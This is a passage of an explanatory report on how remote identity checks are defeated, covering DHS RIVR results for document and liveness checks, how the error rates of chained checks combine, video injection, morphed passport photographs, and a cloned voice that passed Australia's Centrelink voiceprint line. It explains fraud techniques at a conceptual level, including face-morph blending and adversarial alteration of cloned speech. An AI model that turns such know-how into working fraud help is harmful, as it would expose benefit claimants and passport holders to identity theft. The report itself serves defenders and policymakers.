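The document checks did much worse. In part two, seven products examined smartphone pictures of genuine and counterfeit documents (Singal, *Inside DHS's RIVR*, 2026). The counterfeits came through a DHS investigations laboratory. The vendor Microblink reports a total of more than 2,000 documents from 24 states in *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), while Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* mentions only Maryland and California.

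DHS measured security by the share of fraudulent documents a product accepted and usability by the share of genuine documents it rejected. According to Microblink, the minimum standard for each was an error rate of no more than 10%. Five of the seven products failed the security standard, and four failed the usability standard.

Microblink's product met the security goal, accepting 0.88% of fraudulent documents, but it rejected 3.15% of genuine ones. Incode's met the usability goal, rejecting only 0.6% of genuine documents, but it accepted 13.79% of fraudulent ones, about one in seven, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports.

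In the strangest result, one product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents but accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so a forged licence was over three times as likely to pass as a real one. Microblink states that nearly half of the products did no better than chance. It has a commercial interest in its rivals looking bad, but the claim clearly holds for this product.

Part of the difficulty is probably that the software has only a picture taken with the applicant's phone, while an official at a counter can tilt a card, feel its surface or put it under ultraviolet light. Forgers also use different methods. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies identity products, distinguishes between counterfeits made from scratch and genuine documents that someone has altered, and treats whether the original physical document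 was present as a separate question. A product that spots counterfeits well may do worse with a real licence carrying a new photograph.

One way to counter forged documents is to check a digital signature instead of the document's appearance. Kimery (2026), in *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*, reports that the US government's shared sign-in service now accepts driving licences stored on a phone. The issuing state signs the data in the licence, and a forger without the state's secret key can't produce a valid signature, however convincing the licence looks. The signature doesn't prove who is holding the phone, though, so the service still needs to check the person.

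### Fooling the liveness check

Part three dealt with presentation attacks, which include photographs, screens and masks, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. DHS tested six *active* liveness checks, which require the user to do something, and 12 *passive* ones, which only analyse the selfie.

Testers report two error rates for a liveness check. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects.

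Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that active checks tended to be better at detecting attacks, while passive checks tended to be better at accepting genuine users. Three of the six active checks met at least the minimum standard for APCER, the rate at which attacks are accepted as genuine, but only one of the 12 passive checks did. Eight of the passive checks met the minimum for BPCER, which allowed a product to reject up to 5% of genuine users, compared with two of the active ones.

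| Product | Type | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | below 0.5% |

The APCER range of 0% to 3.3% comes from these three companies, which chose to identify themselves publicly, so it describes good products and not the whole field. Of the 11 passive checks that missed the APCER minimum, only two came close to it. A vendor can also announce success on one measure when its product failed on the other. Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track* describes a passive check that rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users but let through too many attacks.

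Identy.io's check accepted none of the attacks but turned away about 6% of genuine users. As with face matching, a stricter setting stops more masks but also rejects more real people, such as those whose camera lens is scratched or who are in a dark room.

Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile depends on how common fraud is. If a million genuine people and 1,000 attackers applied for a service, Identy.io's check would stop every attacker but reject 60,000 genuine people. Paravision's would let in 17 attackers and reject at most 5,000 genuine people. Choosing Identy.io would therefore mean rejecting at least 55,000 more genuine people to stop 17 more attackers, or more than 3,000 for each attacker. If there were 100,000 attackers, it would stop 1,700 more, with about 32 extra rejections for each.

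An attack may still succeed against a system with a measured APCER of 0%. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be around 1%. APCER is also an average over the attacks the testers chose. An APCER of 1.7% could mean that any mask works about once in 60 tries, or that one mask in 60 works every time. The second possibility is worse, because a criminal who found the right mask could use it repeatedly.

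Paravision's chief product officer, Joey Pritikin, argued that passive checks are no longer weaker than active ones. The company's own product supports this, but the other 11 passive products do not. Paravision's product took 2.3 seconds to process a selfie, while a complete transaction with Idemia's active check took 23 seconds on average. Paravision also said that DHS found higher error rates among older people with some active checks. The company was promoting its passive product, but those error rates are worth checking for any pension office choosing a liveness check.

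### How the errors combine

A fraudster has to pass all three stages, which makes it tempting to multiply the error rates. Imagine a service that uses Microblink's document check, Paravision's liveness check and Shufti's face matching. Multiplying the rates at which they wrongly accept someone gives

$$0.0088\times0.017\times0.0002\approx0.00000003$$

or three successes in 100 million attempts. This would be a superb level of security, but the calculation is wrong for almost any real fraud.

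The correct formula for passing the document check ($D$), the liveness check ($L$) and the face match ($M$) is

$$P(D,L,M)=P(D)\times P(L\mid D)\times P(M\mid D,L)$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying the published rates assumes independence, meaning that success at one stage leaves the chance of success at the others unchanged. It also assumes that the fraudster is trying to beat every stage at once, with a forged card, a fake face and a face that doesn't belong to the person on the card. A sensible fraudster would do no such thing. Someone who forges a licence can put their own photograph on it, and then they really are live and really do match.

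The table gives estimates for three more plausible frauds against the same imaginary service, based on the measured error rates and the assumption that a fake face matches as well as a real one.

| Fraud | Passes document check | Passes liveness check | Passes face match | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged licence with the fraudster's own photograph | 0.88% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87% (1 in 115) |
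| Stolen genuine licence and a fake of its owner's face | 96.9% | 1.7% | 99.3% | 1.6% (1 in 61) |
| Stolen genuine licence and the fraudster's own face | 96.9% | 99.5% | 0.02% | 0.02% (1 in 5,200) |

For each fraud, only one stage gives real protection. The simple multiplication gives a success rate more than 500,000 times too low for the fake face on a stolen licence. If the service replaced Microblink's document check with Incode's, the forged licence would succeed about one time in seven, and better face matching would not lower that rate.

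Some frauds do have to beat two checks. The suspect in Murcia allegedly forged the card and the face to match each other. Someone who tried the same against this imaginary service, with a forged licence and a mask, would have to pass both the document check and the liveness check. The chance of passing both is about 1 in 6,700 if the two results are independent. They may well not be, because a criminal with the skill and money to make an excellent card is more likely than most to make an excellent mask, so passing the first check makes passing the second more likely.

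Repeated attempts also help the fraudster. A 1.6% chance of success per attempt gives about a 47% chance of at least one success over 38 independent attempts, the number of applications that police attribute to the Murcia suspect. A service can reduce this risk by limiting retries, but a criminal with many stolen identities can start again under another name.

Genuine users also have to pass all three stages, and with these products between 3.2% and 4.3% of them would fail at least one. The rate is lowest if the same people fail every stage and highest if different people fail each one. A cheap phone or bad lighting can spoil both the picture of the card and the selfie, so the failures probably overlap. That overlap would mean fewer people are locked out, but trying again would be less likely to help them.

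### Video that never came through the camera

The liveness tests did not measure how well products detect injected video. The RIVR attacks involved showing something to a working camera, while the Shanghai group used a phone whose camera never started. A product with an APCER of 0% could therefore still accept every injected video. NIST's earlier evaluation of passive liveness software (2023) also covered only presentation attacks.

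Even a certificate that mentions deepfakes may not cover injection attacks. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) lists deepfake video among the presentation attacks that laboratories must test, so a tester can meet the requirement by playing the video on a screen in front of the phone.

Defenders therefore try to establish where the video came from. Many phones can produce a statement about the state of their own software, signed with a key that the hardware protects. A server can use this statement to reject modified phones like the one in Shanghai, though it may also reject honest people with unusual phones.

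A service can also test whether the video responds to something unpredictable. The phone's screen might flash colours in a random order while the software looks for their reflection on the face. A video prepared in advance can't contain the right reflections, but a fast enough generator could in principle add them live. Another method compares the video with readings from the phone's motion sensors, since a shaky hand should affect both. An attacker who controls the phone may be able to forge any one of these signals, but forging several is harder because they have to agree with one another.

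The problem is harder on live video calls. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams* reports that DHS has asked companies for ways to protect these calls. The department observed that many deepfake detectors can't run on streaming video in real time and that few can handle the variety of methods for making live deepfakes on ordinary computers.

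In September 2026, DHS extended RIVR to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, according to Kimery (2026). The new round includes document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data, with applications opening at different times (Newsroom America, 2026). All the error rates above come from the earlier round, so they don't measure how well the same products would handle these newer fakes.

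### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Another defence is to examine the video itself, instead of the phone, for traces of AI generation. Detectors often do well on the fakes that researchers use to develop them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, made up of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated online in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

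The researchers scored each detector by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher fake-likelihood score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A drop that large from a nearly perfect score leaves a detector close to guessing. Commercial products and open-source models that the researchers had trained further on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

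These results don't translate directly into error rates for a government selfie check. Files on social media have often been compressed, cropped and copied several times, whereas an identity service can require a fresh recording in a format it chooses. But in both settings, a detector trained to recognize fakes from last year's generators may miss fakes from this year's.

The organisers of a British government challenge also concluded that detectors need carefully chosen training data that resembles real use. Participants worked with about two million real and synthetic items and produced 17 submissions, according to Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge*. The organisers moved a few promising entries on to benchmark testing and user trials.

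NIST has not settled how to measure real-time deepfake detection and the prevention of injection attacks. In April 2026, it advertised for a full-time researcher to improve its methods (Michigan Tech, *PREP0003810 Research Associate*, 2026).

### What the rules require

US federal agencies follow NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, completed in 2025. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* notes that the guidelines include the 10% limit on document-checking errors. Five of the seven products in RIVR accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet that limit. The guidelines also require remote identity services to use technical controls that give confidence that images came from a genuine sensor, and to examine submissions for signs of forgery, so a liveness check alone would not be enough.

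The 2024 European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 describes how to test biometric systems' defences against injection attacks. It separates the method an attacker uses to get data into the system from the fake content itself. In the Shanghai case, the modified phone was the method and the animated portrait was the content. Testing them separately matters because a product might block one route for a deepfake and leave another open. The specification is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. More independent laboratories now offer tests of injection defences, according to *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* (Mayhew, 2026), so a government can reasonably ask a supplier for a result.

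The European Union's AI Act is binding but covers only part of this field. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and suppliers must address attacks such as adversarial examples where appropriate. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses includes remote identification, such as a watchlist search, but excludes systems whose only purpose is verification. A selfie check for a tax account would normally be excluded.

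Under the original Act, Article 15 would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a supplier's current duties depend on whether the amendment was adopted, and in what form.

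## Passport photographs blended from two people

A traveller with a morphed passport presents a genuine document and their own face. The deception happened months or years earlier, when someone else applied for the passport with a photograph that blended the two people's faces.

*Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) describes the usual sequence. Someone who wants to travel under another name finds an accomplice willing to share a passport, ideally one who looks similar. They blend their photographs, and the accomplice applies with the blended image. An official accepts it because it resembles the accomplice, who then gives the passport to the impostor.

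The passport's chip holds the photograph, and the issuing state signs the chip's contents. The signature shows only that nobody has changed the picture since the passport was issued, so a passport issued with a morph also has a valid signature. The gate compares the traveller with this stored picture, as Ferrara and Franco (2022) explain, so when the picture is a morph, the gate works as designed but uses a bad reference image.

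### How one picture matches two faces

The classic method starts with landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, which software locates in both photographs. It calculates a weighted average position for each one:

$$p_M=(1-\alpha)\,p_A+\alpha\,p_B$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the positions of the same landmark in the two photographs, and $\alpha$ is the second person's share of the blend. The software warps both pictures until their landmarks sit at the average positions, then mixes the pixels of the warped pictures, $I_A$ and $I_B$, in the same way:

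$$I_M=(1-\alpha)\,I_A+\alpha\,I_B$$

Without the warping, the result would look like a double exposure with two pairs of eyes. Newer methods use generative AI to produce the blended face.

An invented example shows why both people match. Suppose the gate's threshold is 0.60, and Ana has a lookalike, Vera. Age and lighting have slightly changed how each woman looks, so her live face scores 0.80 against her own photograph. The two photographs score 0.35 against each other. If the model places the morph's embedding exactly halfway between the embeddings of the photographs, the morph scores $\sqrt{(1+0.35)/2}\approx0.82$ against each of them. If the changes from ageing and lighting are unrelated to the differences between the women, each live face scores about 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.66 against the morph, which is above the threshold.

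| Photograph in the passport | Ana's live face | Vera's live face | Who passes at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 0.80 | 0.28 | Ana |
| Vera's | 0.28 | 0.80 | Vera |
| An even blend | 0.66 | 0.66 | Both |

If Ana had chosen a stranger whose photograph scored only 0.10 against hers, both would have scored 0.59 and narrowly failed. Resemblance also helps deceive the official who accepts the application. In NIST's guidance, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) note that a morph works best when each person can plausibly claim that the picture shows them alone.

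The two faces don't have to be blended equally. Uwe Seidel, of Germany's federal criminal police, has pointed out that 30% of another person's features can be enough for a match, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. If Vera's share in the example were 30%, she would score 0.51 and Ana 0.76, so Vera would pass only if the threshold were lower. Real models don't follow this geometry exactly, but the same trade-off applies. A blend that favours the applicant is easier to get past an official and harder for the impostor to use.

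### From an idea to a German passport

Busch (2019) traces the idea of blending two people's faces in a passport photograph to a conference presentation in 2004 and a mention in an international standard in 2009. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) first showed that it was feasible. Its abstract is the start of a story about a criminal who wants to take a cheap flight but would be arrested if he used his own passport, so he calls a friend. With a blended photograph, the passport would carry the friend's name, and a search for that name in police records would find nothing.

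In September 2018, the German activist group Peng! said it had obtained a passport with a blended photograph. A member using the group's shared pseudonym, Billie Hoffman, told Vice that the photograph was half her face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. She said officials never mentioned fraud. The passport was part of an art project against mass surveillance.

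In *Mask.ID*, the group boasts of having "hacked" the state-owned company that prints German passports, but the accounts describe only an ordinary application with an altered photograph. The group also wrote that the two women could "theoretically" travel on the same passport, but there is no report of either trying it at a gate. The case therefore shows a failure at the passport office. An official approved a picture that was half a prominent politician, so officials are unlikely to notice a blend of two faces they have never seen.

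### The Slovenian passports

Within about two years, a criminal group was selling the method to migrants. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Franco and colleagues, 2022) cites a September 2021 report by Matjaž Torkar of the Slovenian police that airport police in Ljubljana had detected more than 40 cases in the previous 12 months. The customers were Albanian citizens, and the group offered a route through Vienna and Warsaw to Canada. Slides by NIST also give a total of over 40, but for the whole period "since 2020", so either few further cases came to light after the first report or the slides repeat the earlier count.

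Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) reports on a talk in which Torkar described how the scheme was discovered. In 2020, several passengers on one flight were caught after they had passed through automatic gates. A Polish border guard had noticed one of them. The travellers wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000 each. At those prices, 40 customers would have paid a total of between €600,000 and €1.2 million.

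Torkar explained in NIST's *Q and A Log Day3* (2022) that the group started with its customers and then looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled them. Ferrara and colleagues' slides describe the Albanians as the applicants for the Slovenian passports, but Torkar's account, in which Albanians travelled on passports owned by Slovenians, fits this method better. Police confirmed that all the cases involved morphed photographs and identified both the owners and the users.

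The chips in these passports also held fingerprints. Investigators obtained two of the passports and found that the prints matched the real owner, which helped them prosecute that person. A fingerprint check at the border would therefore have exposed the traveller, even if the face matched well.

Nobody knows how common morphed passports are. The European research project iMARS surveyed 20 agencies. About half had never found a morph, and the rest had found one to five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. People rather than software had spotted most of them. In a later survey at a NIST conference, ten of 112 respondents reported more than 200 incidents each in 2024, and six more reported at least 50 each, according to Biometric Update. Those answers add up to more than 2,300 incidents if no two respondents counted the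 same ones, but some may have included attempts against online services as well as passports. The most convincing fakes are probably missing from the count, as with remote fraud.

### One suspect photograph or two

People vary a lot in how well they spot morphs. For *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022), Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues made 400 morphs from photographs of 48 people to test observers. Løvåsdal, of the Norwegian police directorate, told the 2022 conference that spending longer on a picture made little or no difference to success but that people seemed to improve with practice. Another participant, Una Kelly, suggested that staff might do worse at work than in the study if they knew only a tiny fraction of the pictures were morphs.

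Software can look for a morph in two ways. A *single-image* detector examines only the suspect photograph, for example for odd texture around the irises or nostrils. A *differential* detector compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a live picture taken at a border gate. A passport office handling a first application by post may have no genuine photograph to compare, in which case it can use only single-image detection.

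Single-image detectors work best on morphs made with software they have seen before. A detector trained on examples from a particular program can detect up to 100% of that program's morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils Guidelines to Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts*. With unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall below 40%. Differential detectors are more consistent, detecting 72% to 90% of morphs. The likely reason is that a single-image detector learns the traces a program leaves behind, and a new program leaves different ones. Differential detectors usually build on face recognition, so they can use the mismatch between the traveller's face and the photograph, which remains regardless of how the morph was made.

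NIST has run its public test of morph detectors, now called FATE MORPH, since 2018. It keeps some of the test pictures secret so that developers can't train on them. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own technique. It missed far more when the testers printed and scanned those morphs. Most other detectors classed nearly every scanned photograph as a morph, which would make them useless to an office that accepts paper photographs by post.

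Morph detection has improved a good deal since then. Mei Ngan, who runs the evaluation, said in May 2026 that one of the leading differential detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine cases, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. The results table in NIST's *FATE MORPH*, last updated in January 2026, uses a stricter standard of three false alarms per thousand. NIST has also begun testing *demorphing*, in which software tries to recover the original faces from the blend, which could help investigators identify an accomplice.

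### Using a detector in an office or at a gate

When morphs are rare, a detector that wrongly flags one genuine photograph in a hundred will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a passport office receives a million renewal applications with trusted earlier photographs, and 100 of the new photographs are morphs. A detector with Ngan's figures would flag 72 morphs and about 10,000 genuine photographs, so only about one flag in 140 would be correct. If each flag took ten minutes to check, the work would occupy one employee for about a year. That seems manageable for a passport office. At an airport where 50,000 people a day use the gates, the same detector would stop about 500 honest travellers a day, and each would have to wait for an officer to check them.

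In NIST's August 2025 guidance, Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport office with a low risk of morphs set its detection threshold so that its staff can review each day's false alarms. An office at higher risk could accept more false alarms to catch more morphs. If a remote applicant's photograph is flagged, the passport agency could ask for a new one to be taken in person, as long as the applicant has an office within reach.

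A morph detector at a gate must raise fewer false alarms because the gate's face matcher already rejects some genuine travellers. The guidance offers two ways to offset the extra rejections. The first is to make the matcher slightly less strict, but this also lets through more ordinary impostors and more morphs, which the new detector would then have to catch. The second is to skip morph detection for passports from countries that take applicants' photographs under supervision. This looks safer, although it depends on knowing when a country changed its rules and when it issued each passport. Ngan has also suggested running detectors "behind the scenes" and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which would show how common morphs are without delaying anyone.

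A flag calls for further investigation. Officers can compare scars, moles and ears in the two pictures, or check the image file's metadata for a date or program that contradicts the applicant's account. At a border, they can take a better live photograph. If the new photograph matches the earlier live one well but still scores unusually low against a recent passport photograph, the passport photograph may be a morph. The main complication is that aging can also lower the score. In the example above, Ana scores 0.66 against the morph, but she might score the same against a genuine photograph of herself from nine years ago.

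Passport offices may also be able to detect morphs with the face search they already run to catch duplicate applications. When someone renews a passport, a genuine photograph should match that person's earlier pictures with very high similarity scores, while a morph should produce lower scores and possibly match two different people. NIST's *FRVT MORPH* (2022) presents a method for using the search this way. The method is less useful for a first application if neither person in the morph has a photograph on file.

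### Why better matchers haven't solved the problem

Developers want a matcher to recognise people despite age, glasses and bad lighting, but the same tolerance makes it more likely to accept morphs. Suppose an improved matcher scores Ana at 0.90 against her own photograph instead of 0.80, while the scores between different people's photographs stay the same. Her score against the blend with Vera rises from 0.66 to 0.74. The blend with the stranger, which narrowly failed before, now scores 0.67 and passes.

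NIST sets each matcher's threshold to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons of different people, then measures how often it rejects genuine pairs and how often it matches a morph, or blended photograph, to both contributors. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) summarises the findings as "Accurate FRS [face recognition systems] are more vulnerable!" Ngan's May 2026 results for five leading developers showed that their matchers rejected far fewer genuine pairs than seven years earlier but were little, if at all, less vulnerable to morphs.

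Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports early results from Annalisa Franco, who co-wrote *The Magic Passport*, suggesting that matchers are getting better at resisting morphs, though the attacks are also improving. She used a measure that counts how many matchers a morph deceives and with how many live pictures of each contributor. This matters because gates take several frames and different manufacturers use different matchers. In one example from Ferrara and colleagues, 85% of morphs fooled at least one of four matchers with at least one picture of each person, but only 28% fooled all four with all five pictures. A smuggler who doesn't know which gates a customer will use needs a morph from the smaller group.

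In principle, a good enough matcher could reject morphs. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* argues that a morph shows an identity belonging to neither contributor, so a system that could recognise this would not be vulnerable. In the example, an operator with the improved matcher could raise the threshold to 0.75, which would reject Ana's morph at 0.74 and still accept her genuine photograph at 0.90. However, the higher threshold would also reject some honest travellers with old photographs. Operators have little reason to accept those rejections if they judge matchers only by how well they separate random strangers, since the lower threshold already does that.

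Twins are a better test. NIST slides show two leading matchers confusing twins, and also Ngan and her sister, at thresholds where strangers match less than once in two million comparisons. NIST hopes that if developers solve this problem, morphing "may naturally go away". A matcher needs finer details to tell sisters apart than to tell strangers apart, and a blend of two faces would get many of those details wrong for both people. Most gains in accuracy so far have not been of this kind.

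### Taking the photograph at the office

A more direct remedy is to have passport officials take the photographs, so that applicants cannot submit a blended one. The Slovenian owners would then have received passports showing only their own faces, and the gates would probably have rejected the Albanian customers.

Germany's interior ministry first tried to make live photographs at a government office compulsory, but the final law was less strict, according to Biometric Update's *Live enrolment for German identity documents* (2021). The German Federal Government's *Effectively preventing manipulation* explains that since May 2025, applicants have had to use either a picture taken at the office or a digital one that a private provider sends directly to the authorities. The state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei has installed its own capture devices at about 5,500 locations. They check for masks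 and screens, and choose the best picture from a one-second video.

In August 2025, however, only about half of the photographs came from devices on site, and the rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud. A secure connection from a photographer's shop stops the applicant from altering the picture in transit, but a dishonest photographer could still alter it before sending it. An impostor willing to pay €30,000 for a passport could offer a photographer a substantial bribe. Ngan and Grother therefore recommend training and vetting photographers, and consider photographs from unsupervised equipment less trustworthy than those taken live by an attendant. An unattended booth also needs a good liveness check, or an applicant could hold up a morph on a tablet.

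The change doesn't affect passports already in use. Most German adults' passports last ten years, so a morph that an office accepted in April 2025 could keep working until April 2035. Recalling every passport with a photograph supplied by its owner would be extremely expensive, and the state has no list of the suspicious ones. It could run detectors on its stored photographs, but the detectors would mostly have to judge each image on its own, and such checks are weakest against unfamiliar morphing methods.

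Germany also cannot decide how other countries take their passport photographs. Busch notes that Norway and Sweden already photograph applicants live, but the EU's 2019 regulation on identity cards says only that member states "could consider" doing so. A smuggling group can look for accomplices in any country that still accepts pictures from applicants, and German border gates will have to read the resulting passports. Fingerprints offer a check on these passports that doesn't depend on the photograph. EU passports generally contain two fingerprints, usually taken in person, but a border force can use them only if it has the equipment, the time and the issuing country's permission to read them.

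## A cloned voice accepted by Australia's benefits telephone line

Some government telephone lines check callers' identities by their voices. Services Australia, which runs the benefits service Centrelink, lets customers enrol a *voiceprint*, a stored model of how they speak. In March 2023, Guardian Australia reported that its journalist Nick Evershed had used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his Centrelink account.

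### What the journalist needed

Evershed made the copy with a free AI tool and four minutes of recorded speech, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. The only other thing he needed was his customer reference number. YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* notes that the government prints this number on its letters to customers. Anyone who gets into such an account can see payment records and bank details and order replacement healthcare and concession cards.

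He didn't need a PIN or the answers to security questions, because the voiceprint replaces both. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* tells callers to enter their number and repeat the phrase "In Australia, my voice identifies me". Everyone uses the same phrase, so a fraudster can prepare one recording and listen to it before calling. The agency also doesn't control the caller's phone, so the fraudster could play the recording through a loudspeaker (a presentation attack) or feed it into the call from a computer (an injection attack).

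It is hard to say how often a clone would succeed. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* notes that the Guardian article didn't include the number of attempts Evershed made. The software came from Nuance, a company owned by Microsoft, which referred the Guardian to a blog post claiming 86% to 99% accuracy in detecting synthetic voices. If accuracy here means the share of fakes caught, between one in 100 and one in seven would get through, so Evershed's success is consistent with the supplier's figures.

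The experiment was also easier than a real theft in one respect, because Evershed owned the account and a check on the caller's location or usual phone might have found nothing unusual.

### What the agencies did next

Hank Jongen of Services Australia called voice recognition a "highly secure authentication method". He said the agency continually scanned for threats and applied extra tests when it noticed a customer using the system in an unusual way. According to HR Career's *Voice tool fooled*, the agency declined to say whether it would change or remove voiceprints.

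In November 2026 the agency still offered voiceprints on its website as an optional replacement for PINs and security questions, and still told customers there that the system could detect impostors and recordings.

The Australian Taxation Office has also kept using voiceprints. It announced new protections against identity fraud in November 2023. In *ATO launches new protections against rising tide of fraud* (2023), deputy commissioner John Ford named AI and data breaches among the reasons for the growing risk. The office's *Privacy notice* (2026) says that people enrolling a voiceprint must give their date of birth and a tax file number or business number. Those who don't enrol have to answer a series of questions on every call. The office also creates some voiceprints to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records.

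Dropping the technology would be expensive. At the time of the demonstration, 3.8 million Centrelink customers used voiceprints and 7.1 million taxpayers had registered one. Biometric Update's *Australian tax office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics* reports that the tax office's system had cut the average enquiry by 48 seconds, or about 13,000 hours per million calls.

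The supplier's commitment is less certain, which matters because software that detects synthetic speech needs updating as voice cloning improves. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* quotes an industry specialist, Smallman, who suggested that Nuance's product had not officially been on sale since July 2024, although customers were still buying and using it. Neither Australian agency's page names the software the agency uses now.

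### Checking the speaker and checking for a fake

Voice authentication usually involves two separate checks. *Speaker verification* tests whether the voice sounds like the enrolled person's, and a *spoofing countermeasure*, or synthetic-speech detector, tests whether a human produced it.

Speaker verification works much like face verification. Australian Government Architecture, a government catalogue of digital systems, describes the Services Australia voiceprint as a mathematical model based on spectrograms, which chart how much energy a sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. In a modern system, the voiceprint is an embedding of the enrolment recordings, which the system compares with an embedding of each new call. A typical rule for accepting the caller is

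$$s(e_{\text{call}},e_{\text{enrolled}})>\tau_1\quad\text{and}\quad d(x)>\tau_2$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the two embeddings, $d(x)$ is the detector's score for how human the recording $x$ sounds, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two thresholds. As a third test, some services ask the caller to say a random phrase and use speech-to-text software to check that the caller said it.

The detector is necessary because a good clone is expected to pass speaker verification. Verification has to tolerate colds, background noise and cheap phones, and cloning software is designed to reproduce the features that verification compares. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) reports experiments at the University of Waterloo in which five verification systems accepted between 60% and nearly 100% of a set of good fakes. Amazon's commercial system, which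 had no detector at the time, accepted 69%.

### What the telephone line removes

Digital audio can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. A recording with 16,000 samples a second covers sound up to 8 kHz, while a traditional phone call, with 8,000, stops at 4 kHz. The call therefore loses much of the hiss in an "s", along with some of the cloning software's flaws that a deepfake detector could use as evidence. Speaker verification can still work because the resonances that help distinguish speakers are largely below 4 kHz.

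Another problem is that phone networks compress speech to save bandwidth, which discards detail and adds small distortions. A detector trained on clean recordings may mistake these distortions for signs of a fake or miss the signs it was trained to detect.

Kassis and Hengartner measured the effect by calling a call-centre system they had set up and running the received audio through the detectors. Six of their 14 detectors were unsuitable for phone audio. Seven others worked after the researchers adjusted their thresholds, but they accepted far more fakes than before. The best detector, designed to handle phone calls, did slightly better over the phone.

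| Fakes accepted | Best detector | Seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, sent as a digital file | 1.9% | 1.9–3.2% |
| Unaltered, sent by phone | 1.5% | 8.1–13.8% |
| Adversarially altered, sent as a digital file | 11.6% | 12.0–65.8% |
| Adversarially altered, sent by phone | 6.0% | 22.2–57.5% |

### Altering a clone to fool the detector

The altered fakes in the table are adversarial examples, but the researchers made them without following any one detector's gradient. They suspected that detectors of many designs rely on the same few signs of machine speech, such as pauses that lack the sound of someone breathing in a room. Their program removed or disguised these signs while keeping the words and the victim's voice recognisable. It needed no access to the target system and took about four seconds, which is fast enough to answer a request for a random phrase. Asking callers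 for a new phrase each time would therefore stop replayed recordings but not this attack.

The test used 474 fakes of 48 speakers, made with 13 methods. The researchers listened to a few thousand fakes and chose these for their quality, so the results apply to a capable attacker.

The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports a success rate of up to 99% within six attempts, a figure that applies to some of the less sophisticated systems. Across all combinations of detector and verification system, the rate ranged from about 10% to 99%. The audio was sent as digital files, as a banking app might send it, rather than over phone calls.

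They also assume that the attempts are independent. In that case, a 99% chance of success over six attempts corresponds to about a 54% chance on a single attempt. If a detector rejects a clone for a reason that affects every recording of it, further attempts help much less.

For a phone line, the most relevant figure is the 6.0% success rate against the best detector. An attacker whose clone always passed speaker verification would have about a 17% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent calls, compared with 4.5% for unaltered fakes. That is too high for a service that relies on the voice alone. However, these detectors date from 2022 or earlier, and Amazon added one to its system after the researchers reported their findings.

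### How much detectors have improved

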